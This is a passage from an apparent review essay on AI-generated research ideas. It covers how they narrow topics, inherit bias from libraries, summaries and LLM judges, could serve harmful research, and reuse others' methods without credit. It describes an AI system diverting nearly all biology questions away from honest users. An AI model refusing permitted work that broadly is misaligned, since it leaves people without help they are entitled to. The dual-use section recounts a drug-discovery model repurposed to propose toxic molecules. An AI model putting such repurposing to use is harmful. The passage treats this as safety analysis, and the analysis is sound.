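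Grant proposals, which are closer to the stage at which people choose ideas, suggest the opposite. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied confidential proposals from two large universities and all public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated from word patterns how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, then ranked each abstract by its distance from the work that the same agency had funded the year before. High rather than low AI use was associated with a drop of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards, meaning that the abstracts were closer to the previous year's funded work.

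The study compared each investigator's proposals with that person's other proposals, so the drop doesn't arise because cautious people use more AI. Similar wording doesn't explain it either, because when the team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, their distance from earlier work hardly changed. But the study can't rule out that researchers use AI mainly for their safe, routine proposals. At the NIH, proposals with higher AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while the NSF showed no such link. If that advantage is real, NIH applicants have a reason to keep using AI.

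### Monocultures and illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett set out the fullest argument for why such narrowing would be hard to notice. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, they distinguished a monoculture of knowing, in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI, from a monoculture of knowers, in which science loses the variety of standpoints that different people bring to it.

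In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) explain how the first kind could arise. Developers make many choices when they build a tool, such as how to turn a question into something measurable and which results to rank first. Teams short of time or expertise adopt the tool because it works, and unknowingly adopt those choices too. They may then have what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis but explore only those the tool can handle.

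AI can analyse millions of teenagers' messages, but it can't spend a year with twenty families. If researchers studying teenage loneliness spent a decade on messages, they might have hundreds of findings and think their work was thorough, although nobody had looked at what happens at the dinner table. Messeri and Crockett describe two related illusions. People can mistake a tool's accurate predictions for their own understanding of why something happens, and they can think a tool is neutral when it reflects the standpoint of its makers and its data.

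Messeri and Crockett's argument is plausible, but it is about what scientists believe, which counting papers can't test. Hao's results are consistent with their argument, but also with scientists knowingly picking the easier problems.

Fazelpour and colleagues used a simulation to study when giving every research team the same AI advice does harm. Each simulated team makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several others. In drug research, for example, the best way to screen compounds might depend on how patients will take the drug. The AI advises only on the computational choices. Uniform advice helped only if those choices could be settled separately from the rest and the teams relied on the AI moderately. Otherwise, the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped in many more cases. The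 model shows that uniform advice can slow science down, but not how often choices in real research depend on each other in this way.

### Who steers when a few companies supply the models?

The companies that build the leading models decide what text the models learn from, which answers to reward in training and which requests the models should refuse. These decisions could influence research without anyone intending it. Castro-Torres and colleagues list the power of large technology companies among critics' worries about AI in science.

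Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) gives some evidence of one supplier's reach. It reports that OpenAI counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, up nearly 50% in a year. The count is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how many senders were scientists or whether the replies changed what anyone studied.

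Evidence of steering is much weaker. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured mostly predates commercial chatbots, and it involved methods such as support vector machines that researchers could run themselves, so today's model suppliers can't have caused most of it. Bao and colleagues found that models from the same company were no more alike than models from competing companies. This suggests that no single company has a distinctive influence on ideas, and that competition between suppliers won't add much variety.

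The clearest sign so far that AI companies influence what scientists study comes from mathematics, where some young researchers have dropped projects because they expect a company's model to finish them first. Here the company affects the choice of problem just by having a strong model. To show that a model's advice influences the choice, someone would need to know which model each scientist used and check whether the scientist's topics shifted when the company changed that model. The studies of published papers above don't record which model each scientist used.

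Researchers who study the problem can have ties to these companies too. James Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, has a commercial affiliation with Google. The paper discloses this and states that Google had no role in the study.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Science may not need a remedy for this narrowing. *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says it "does not have to be a negative". Hao and colleagues agree that overlapping work can help with replication and lead to solid solutions sooner. In their supplement, they also compared 252 subfields and found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and either its citations or how far its papers displaced earlier work. They infer that breadth does no harm, but the result doesn't show that it helps either. The best argument for breadth is that nobody knows in advance which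 neglected question will matter, and average citations are a poor measure of this benefit.

Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data, instead of only analysing existing data. The University of Chicago, where Evans works, adds that funders should reward research in areas with little data. If, as proposed, scientists go where the data are, new data should draw them to neglected topics.

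The weak correlation between data and AI use suggests that paying for new datasets would have a modest effect, and some questions will stay short of data however much anyone spends. Funders would also have to decide which neglected topics deserve the money, since some are neglected for good reason. They could cheaply test whether datasets attract researchers by listing comparable topics that lack data, paying for datasets in a random half, and counting how many researchers start working on the topics in each half over the next five years.

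Automated laboratories could produce some of the new data and would also ease the backlog of untested hypotheses that many laboratory scientists report. But robots are best at standard procedures that they can repeat thousands of times, so scientists might start to favor questions that suit robots instead of questions that already have plenty of data.

A third proposal, in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, is to build AI systems that look for surprising results. By flagging results its model had rated unlikely, such a system could point scientists to findings they would otherwise dismiss as noise. However, most surprising results are errors, and someone has to spend time finding out which are real. The scientists in Bao's survey cared much more about whether an AI hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new, so they might ignore such a system unless funders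 also paid for the work that failed.

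## What biases do AI ideas inherit from their sources?

A system that generates research ideas from published papers tends to repeat whatever those papers over-represent. Bias here means systematically favouring some topics, authors or kinds of finding more than their merit justifies. It can enter when developers choose the papers, when a model summarises them, when a search picks out a few, when a model writes ideas from those, and when an LLM judge selects which ideas to keep.

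Small biases matter because they multiply across steps. If 60% of a library is about topic A, the odds of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A step that slightly favours A might multiply those odds by 1.15, which raises A's share to 63%. Three such steps raise it to nearly 70%, although no single step would look alarming.

### Which papers get into the library

PaperGym's seeds all come from major machine-learning conferences, but much larger collections have gaps too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, warns that the catalogue OpenAlex under-represents research in languages other than English, some conferences, and grey literature such as reports that never appeared in a journal. The auditors could try to extract the full text of only 26% of their 18,574 papers, and those were not a random sample. An ideation system that needs full texts would face the same limit.

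Free access also affects which years a library covers. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) observes that AI-generated reviews rely only on papers available online, which favours recent work, and that researchers don't notice what is missing. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) discusses work by Poe and Dryer, who found a "missing middle" in such reviews. The reviews cited a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers since 2023, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blame paywalls, which may explain the gap. But many of the classics are presumably behind paywalls too, so models may know those from training.

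Measurements of regional bias come from news, not research. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with language models on 1,901 current events in nine countries. Only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was local, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the models. Searches for local research might have the same problem, especially for work in Spanish or Portuguese.

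The published record also favours positive findings, but models favour them even without a library of papers to draw on. In Bao and colleagues' study, the models that rarely proposed null hypotheses were given no seed papers, so this tendency must have come from their training or from how the researchers posed the puzzles. Giving them a library of published papers would be unlikely to correct it.

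### What the summaries leave out

PaperGym's summaries seem accurate. The LLM judge gave them an average of 4.82 out of 5 for grounding. When Choi and Song deliberately paired seeds with the wrong papers, every score fell to 1. Letting the model search a paper as it worked raised the specificity score from 4.22 to 4.76.

An accurate summary can still be one-sided. A seed has no separate place for evidence that its mechanism failed. The specificity score also rewards concrete technical details, and a paper introducing an algorithm is likely to have more of these than a paper reporting interviews. Neither score would show that some kinds of paper lose more than others when a model condenses them.

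Models tend to describe earlier work less critically than people do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real references and new sentences. About 19% of the human sentences disagreed with the cited work or claimed to improve on it, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. The models replaced critical sentences with supporting ones 13% to 31% of the time, but replaced supporting sentences with critical ones only 4% to 8% of the time.

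The models' input included only the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of each gap, which may not always have been enough to show that a criticism belonged there. A model that summarises a whole paper might do better. But giving GPT-5.1 live web search hardly changed the result, which suggests that access to more documents isn't enough.

### Which seeds have the most influence

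Similarity search favours the field whose language is used to describe the problem. With the original wording, PaperGym's search returned seeds from five of the seven fields on average. Rewording the problem for each field brought in all seven, but the seeds' average relevance fell from 2.16 to 1.73 out of 5, or to 1.91 when the judge could see the rewording.

Prestige can influence which papers a model chooses. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a question and ten computer-science papers and asked for the best paper. They then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between high- and low-prestige papers but left the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their choice in 39% of cases, usually in favour of the paper that now looked more prestigious. In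 a pilot, venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. But chance would not explain why they favoured prestige. Telling the models to ignore prestige did not reliably help. A mild instruction made three commercial models change their choices more often, and instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its effect. It would be simpler to leave venues, names and citation counts out of the seeds.

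The order of the papers matters too. Wang and colleagues gave models eight papers, had them write an idea, then removed one paper at a time and recalculated the probability of each word in the same idea. They scored a paper's influence as

influence of paper k = average over the words of JS(P, P₋ₖ)

where P is the set of probabilities for the next word with all eight papers, P₋ₖ is the same set without paper k, and JS is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. If all eight papers had equal influence, each would have 12.5% of the total. The first paper had 21.7% to 34.5%, depending on the model, even when Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers. No other position averaged more than 16.4%. In 79.3% of the ideas, just one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts, from the motivation to the plan for testing it.

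These scores measure effects on wording, and a source that affects the wording may not be where the idea came from. Still, a system that lists papers by citation count would give the most cited one an extra advantage. Position may matter less for which sources an AI search tool cites. *CITECHOICE* (2026) found signs of a position effect in an exploratory test, but the effect disappeared in 56 new pairs of sources.

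### What trained-in knowledge adds

Researchers have measured bias in what models learn from training by asking them for references without letting them search. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025, first released in 2024), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers without their reference lists and asked it to supply the missing references. The suggested papers that actually exist had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. The gap remained after the team accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

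In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Only 43% matched a real paper. Of those, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the human references. A model probably reproduces references to famous papers more accurately, so counting only real references could exaggerate the bias toward them. But the gap remained when the team compared the real references with an equal number of the most-cited human references.

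Later models show the same preference. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real references from ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. This comparison overstates the difference between models and people, because people also cite famous papers more than typical ones. Liu and colleagues compared models with human authors directly and found that the models' references had up to 4.5 times as many citations. The gap was largest for references used to support a claim. It was much smaller for references used to criticise earlier work, and two models chose less-cited papers than people did for that purpose.

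Models reduce some human biases. In the same experiment, citations to oneself or direct collaborators made up 7% to 10% of people's citations, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the models'. A lower share isn't always better, since scientists often build on their own work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that biases by country, gender and ethnicity were weaker in models' references than in actual citations.

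A reference list is only indirect evidence of what a model drew on for an idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with human papers and found that the proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. Models may therefore inherit a field's choice of subject more than its methods. However, two people are also more likely to pick the same broad problem than the same detailed plan.

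### Topics that models over- and under-represent

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured which topics become more or less prominent when a model is trained to answer questions. The team asked models for solutions to climate change, not research ideas. In eight model families, they compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had been trained further. Each model answered 64 versions of the question 50 times, and the team sorted the answers into 48 topics.

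Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in the large, further-trained models than in the base models. The paper describes this as 45 times more likely, but odds are different from probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 5% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 70%, which is 14 times as often.

Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common, although newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy more. When Peter and colleagues also asked about poverty and homelessness, further training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income by about 27 and divided the odds of mentioning reforms to landlordship by about 22.

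The wording of the questions probably increased the effect. Some asked for a one-sentence answer giving the "best" or "most promising" solution, and a model that follows instructions well will give a short, mainstream answer. But a researcher who asks for the most promising direction in a field uses much the same wording, and may get the same kind of answer. Base models are also not a neutral standard, because their training text has biases too.

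### Which ideas an LLM judge keeps

Strong LLM judges now sometimes agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Liu and colleagues, the team behind InsightPro, had three experts and several models score 72 ideas without knowing which system wrote them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 between experts. The weakest model's correlation was 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, but the comparison covered only ten pairs of reports. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports 72% agreement on originality and 77% on predicted impact.

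Other tests went much worse. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts and models compared research questions by how non-obvious they were. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with a model as little as 22% of the time. The experts thought many AI-generated questions imitated the structure of a research gap without being very original, and the models may have rewarded the imitation. Bao and colleagues found that LLM judges often gave ideas nearly identical, middling ratings. A judge that works well on one kind of idea may not work on another.

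Agreement with experts also doesn't rule out bias, because experts and judges may share it. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals, then compared the words in the higher- and lower-scoring halves. Keeping only the higher-scoring half would change the mix of topics as follows.

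| Word in the title or abstract | Share of all articles | Share of the higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Genes | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Virus | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Hospital | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Questionnaire | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Students | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Thelwall acknowledges that the articles on viruses may really have been better. But a second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, so at least one of them must be biased. The word that best predicted a high score from GPT-OSS-120B was "we", which suggests that writing style also affects the scores. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order can matter too, because judges often recognised the better of two papers when it came first but not when it came second.

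### When generated ideas return to the library

AI-generated ideas can also become source material. Developers might add them directly to a library, or scientists might publish papers based on them, and those papers might later enter a library or a model's training text. Any bias in the ideas then carries over to the next set.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a library has 1,000 seeds, 60% of them about topic A, and the generator multiplies A's odds by 1.5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, so A makes up 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of new ideas. Adding 1,000 of these ideas to the library raises A's share of the library to 65%. The table shows what happens if the developers keep doubling the library this way.

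| Seeds in the library | A's share of the library | A's share of new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 65% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 69% | 77% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 80% |

A's share of the library would pass 90% at the tenth doubling, when the library had about a million seeds. New human work slows the feedback. If half of each addition came from human papers that were still 60% about A, A's share would level off at about 68%. If the developers labelled AI-generated ideas and kept them out of the library, A's share would stay at 60%, though 69% of new ideas would still be about A.

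Peter and colleagues discuss a broader danger called knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. In the example, no seeds disappear from the library, and the number on other topics grows from 400 to about 1,240 after two doublings. But they make up a smaller share of the library, so a system that picks a fixed number of seeds at random will pick fewer of them.

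Training a model on AI-generated ideas can make it lose a topic completely. If one idea in 1,000 is about a rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 ideas has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on that sample would have no information about the disease. Keeping the original human papers in the training text would prevent this. Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which models became less diverse after training on AI output, but none of the experiments described here tested a research ideation system over repeated rounds of such training.

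### Can a curated library reduce bias?

A library is easier to inspect and rebalance than trained-in knowledge, but developers would have to allow for the model's own preferences. In the example, if the library were split evenly between A and other topics, 60% of the ideas would still be about A. To get an even split of ideas, the developers would have to reduce A to 40% of the library.

This works only if the model bases its ideas on the library. Wang and colleagues showed that giving models different sets of papers usually leads to a wider range of ideas, but the benefit may be fading. Across four model families, ideas written from papers were slightly more varied on average than unaided ideas with the 2025 versions, but slightly less varied with the 2026 versions, mainly because the unaided ideas had become more diverse. Papers still improved the quality of ideas, and by more than before.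 The variety results don't show whether a library corrects a bias toward famous work, since it could do so without making ideas more varied.

A badly chosen library could be worse than none, because a model's training data covers far more than a few hundred conference papers and may include work that the library excludes. Rebalancing also can't supply studies that nobody published. Someone also has to choose the balance. The number of papers on a disease partly reflects past funding, so matching the literature would preserve old priorities, while giving every topic equal space would favour small topics. With a curated library, other people can at least see the choice and dispute it.

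A curated library can therefore reduce some biases in principle, but the experiments so far don't show how much. Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same problems with no papers, with an ordinary library and with a rebalanced library, then comparing the topics and sources of its ideas.

### What an audit would measure

Auditors would need to test each step separately, because they can't tell from the final ideas alone which step introduced a bias. They would first compare the library with a broader catalogue by year, venue, language, country and type of result, allowing for the catalogue's own gaps. To test the summaries, experts could read a sample of papers and check whether the papers' limitations and negative findings appear in the seeds.

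At the retrieval step, auditors would count how often the system selects each seed. They could also shuffle the seeds or, as Jinadu and colleagues did, swap the details that signal prestige. If these changes altered the ideas more than rerunning the same prompt does, the system would be responding to something other than the seeds' content.

To measure the generator's preference for a topic, auditors would compare its share of the seeds the model received, s, with its share of the resulting ideas, t:

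multiplier = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

A multiplier of 1 means the generator adds no lean. Researchers would need about 210 independent ideas to tell a multiplier of 1.5 from 1 four times out of five when the topic makes up 60% of the seeds. To compare many topics at once, they could use the total variation distance, one of the measures Chen and colleagues used to compare human and AI ideas. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each topic's shares of the two sets, and gives the proportion of ideas in one set that would have to change topic to match the other. Running the generator without seeds would show which topics it favours from training alone.

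To test the judge, auditors would compare the share of ideas it keeps on each topic with the share kept by experts who don't know where the ideas came from. They could also rewrite the same ideas in different styles to see whether the scores change. The experts should include people who work on the neglected topics, since a panel drawn from the dominant field may have the same biases as the judge.

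## Can idea-generating AI serve harmful research?

A system that can propose helpful research can usually propose harmful research too, because both draw on much the same knowledge. A drug-discovery model has to predict which compounds are toxic to avoid them, but someone could use the same predictions to find them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

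In 2022 a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed how easily a drug-discovery tool can be repurposed. For a Swiss security conference, its scientists set their model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and the model proposed toxic molecules. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described the exercise as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. Urbina told Scientific American (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*) that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team did not make or test the molecules, so the exercise did not show that anyone could make them or that the predictions were right.

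The conference, which meets every two years to look for security threats in new chemistry and biology, gave the exercise a policy audience from the start. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs, and the US National Academies later hosted slides on it by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), however, called the threat unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair point, since someone who could make a new weapon could probably make an old one. But the 2022 model needed specialists to run it, whereas current idea-generating systems take requests in ordinary language.

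### Ideas and experiments as points of control

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes the hazard of acquiring dangerous information from the hazard of gaining a dangerous capability. An ideation system mainly creates the information hazard, but it can also create the capability hazard if a user can send its plans to an automated laboratory.

Harmful research is easier to stop at the idea stage, before anyone has bought materials or made anything dangerous. But the purpose of a research idea may not be clear from its text. A vaccine developer and an attacker might both want to know why a virus spreads easily. Also, nobody can take back an idea once someone has read it.

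An experiment needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, so suppliers and institutions have chances to check who is doing it and why. These checks come later than screening the ideas, when less time remains to prevent harm. In computer security they may not exist, because a person can think of an attack and carry it out on the same machine. Screening ideas therefore matters more in computing than in biology, where physical checks can catch some of what screening misses.

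### How developers screen research goals

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind tested Co-Scientist's classifiers on 1,200 dangerous goals across 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones, curated with the help of language models. The system passed every check. If that means it made no errors, it would probably accept fewer than 1 in 400 such dangerous goals. Real users' goals may be harder to classify, and Google DeepMind's team called the analysis preliminary.

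False alarms are also a problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose scientists submit a million goals, ten of them harmful, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless goal in a thousand. Even if it catches all ten, about 99% of the goals it flags will be harmless. The Co-Scientist test can't rule out a false-alarm rate that high, because a classifier with that rate would still make no errors on 2,000 safe goals about one time in seven.

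Checking the goal is also not enough, because a safe goal can lead to an unsafe hypothesis, as the Co-Scientist team acknowledges. Some research prototypes therefore keep checking as the work proceeds. In *SafeScientist* (2025), several agents discuss a research idea while a "defense agent" looks for risks. In one example, it recommended that any data suggesting a potential weapon trigger an immediate review. *SciTrace* (2026) checks the idea, the experiment and the written paper, and carries warnings forward, so a worrying idea leads to closer scrutiny of the experiment even if the experiment looks routine on its own.

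Companies that supply general-purpose models screen individual requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It accepted that this would frustrate honest users, because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier that screens these questions, which cut diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help with more health and education questions, but Anthropic said it was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

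Anthropic gives vetted professionals and organisations a version of its AI with looser restrictions. This makes sense when the purpose isn't clear from the request itself, because the company can consider who is asking. But it could disadvantage scientists at small or little-known institutions if they find it harder to prove who they are. Anyone who runs such a programme should publish how often it rejects applicants and how long approval takes.

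### Is practical skill the real bottleneck?

Some biologists doubt that a lack of ideas is what stops people from doing harm. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and struggle to put into words. On this view, better ideas would make little difference to someone who could not carry them out.

The strongest evidence on this question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models from three companies. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result can't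 be explained by classifiers blocking answers.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Its results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others. The AI group got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people in that group completed the step. After seeing the results, the team devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

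Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. This fits the idea that manual skill was the obstacle. But the models also made factual mistakes, and although AI users asked for their first materials sooner than the others, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could fix that without improving users' manual skill.

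On computer-based tasks, AI helped novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison with experts deserves some caution, because only ten novices took the written tests and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the gap between the two groups of novices is large enough to show that AI lowers the knowledge barrier.

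The trials therefore support a limited version of the bottleneck argument, that in mid-2025 AI gave novices knowledge much more readily than laboratory skill. But a well-funded group can hire skilled people and may instead lack specialist knowledge or good ideas. Automated laboratories could also replace some manual skill. Neither trial tested these cases, or whether AI could produce a dangerous idea that experts had not already had.

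### The AI companies' own risk assessments

In 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for capability in biology and chemistry and added the corresponding safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the rating was warranted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three models in that family, including the smallest. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the largest of the three and reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model was highly capable on all the group's biology tests.

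Anthropic separates the risk from known weapons (CB-1) from the risk from novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, said the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic still judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

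Building a known weapon requires no new idea, so an idea generator adds little risk beyond that of an ordinary chatbot. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor, and part of that talent is knowing which ideas are worth trying. The bottleneck argument is therefore weakest for novel weapons, where an ideation system seems likely to help most.

The companies' ratings don't measure how likely an attack is. A company may rate a model high-risk as a precaution, as OpenAI did in 2025, and has a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic's CB-1 judgment does not contradict Hong and colleagues' trial, because the trial used models more than a year older and people with less relevant experience.

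### Where US policy stands

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use biology. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. Applicants must state in writing whether their work could fall into this category. An independent panel must review proposals that might, and it may audit up to a quarter of the statements that deny it. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

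The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences puts few restrictions on generating ideas. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

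The policy also defines covered research by its likely results instead of by a list. This suits AI-generated ideas, which may not resemble anything on a list, but it requires experts to predict an experiment's results. The policy covers results that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they consider possible but highly unlikely. Experts may find it hard to tell the two apart for an unfamiliar idea.

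Scientists had already complained that the rules were unclear. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

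A separate policy controls access to materials. On 5 November 2026 the White House required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027. They don't cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to pass a law that does. Two bipartisan bills are pending. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June 2026.

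Local review committees may also soon have more work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that ethics boards will receive many more AI-generated proposals, and suggests automated checks for simple, low-risk ones. This could give reviewers more time for harder cases, provided someone regularly reviews a sample of the proposals the software approves.

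### Source records and open seed libraries

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends logging, audits and institutional review alongside physical controls such as human approval for high-risk experiments. A provenance record would make the audits more useful. If a harmless goal led to a dangerous hypothesis, the record could help auditors see whether the user asked for the dangerous element or the system took it from a retrieved paper. If it came from a paper, they could look for other ideas that drew on the same one.

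Such a record might put dangerous ideas and the unpublished plans of honest scientists in one place, so developers would need to limit who could read it.

Open seed libraries are harder to oversee because their developers can't recall copies or see how people use them. The seeds in Choi and Song's library cover only machine learning, but someone could build a similar library for virology. Checking each seed separately would not be enough, since two harmless findings might be dangerous together. A library of 1,000 seeds contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, too many for people to review.

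Removing the riskiest seeds might not achieve much either. The original papers would still be public, and a model may have learned from them in training. A system also may not depend heavily on any particular seed, since random seeds did about as well as chosen ones in Choi and Song's experiment. Removing whole fields would go further but would also deprive vaccine researchers of useful ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues for controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead, because too much secrecy can obstruct public-health work and independent safety research.

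One clear safety advantage of open libraries is that outsiders can inspect them. According to the same review, someone could plant fabricated papers to skew the hypotheses a system generates. If an outsider spotted one in an open library, developers who kept provenance records could find the ideas that drew on it and warn the people using them.

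## How often do AI ideas repeat earlier work without credit?

An AI system that generates research ideas can also harm people when its subject is safe, by presenting someone's published method as new. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how often this happens. It found that 12 of 50 AI-written research documents (24%) took all or much of their method from earlier papers without credit. Those documents came from 2024 models. Rates in studies of newer models vary from under 1% to about 30%, largely because the studies count different things.

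### Fifty documents and thirteen experts

Forty of the 50 documents came from the agent that Si and colleagues built for their 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas. Gupta and Pruthi used it to write new proposals on 12 topics. Twelve experts each chose three proposals that suited their specialities from a set of five and examined them, 36 in total. The other 14 documents were examples that the developers of Si's agent and of the first AI Scientist had already published. Gupta, the thirteenth expert, examined ten of those.

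The experts looked for earlier work that overlapped with each document and scored the overlap from 1 to 5.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The document is fairly similar to some papers but doesn't match any small group of them |
| 2 | The document slightly resembles earlier work |
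| 1 | The document is completely novel |

The experts gave 18 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors for their view and adjusted the scores. Twelve documents remained at 4 or above, seven with a 5 (14%) and five with a 4 (10%). The experts gave another 32% of the documents a 3, but none of the earlier papers' authors confirmed those scores. Only two documents received a 1.

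### One matched pair

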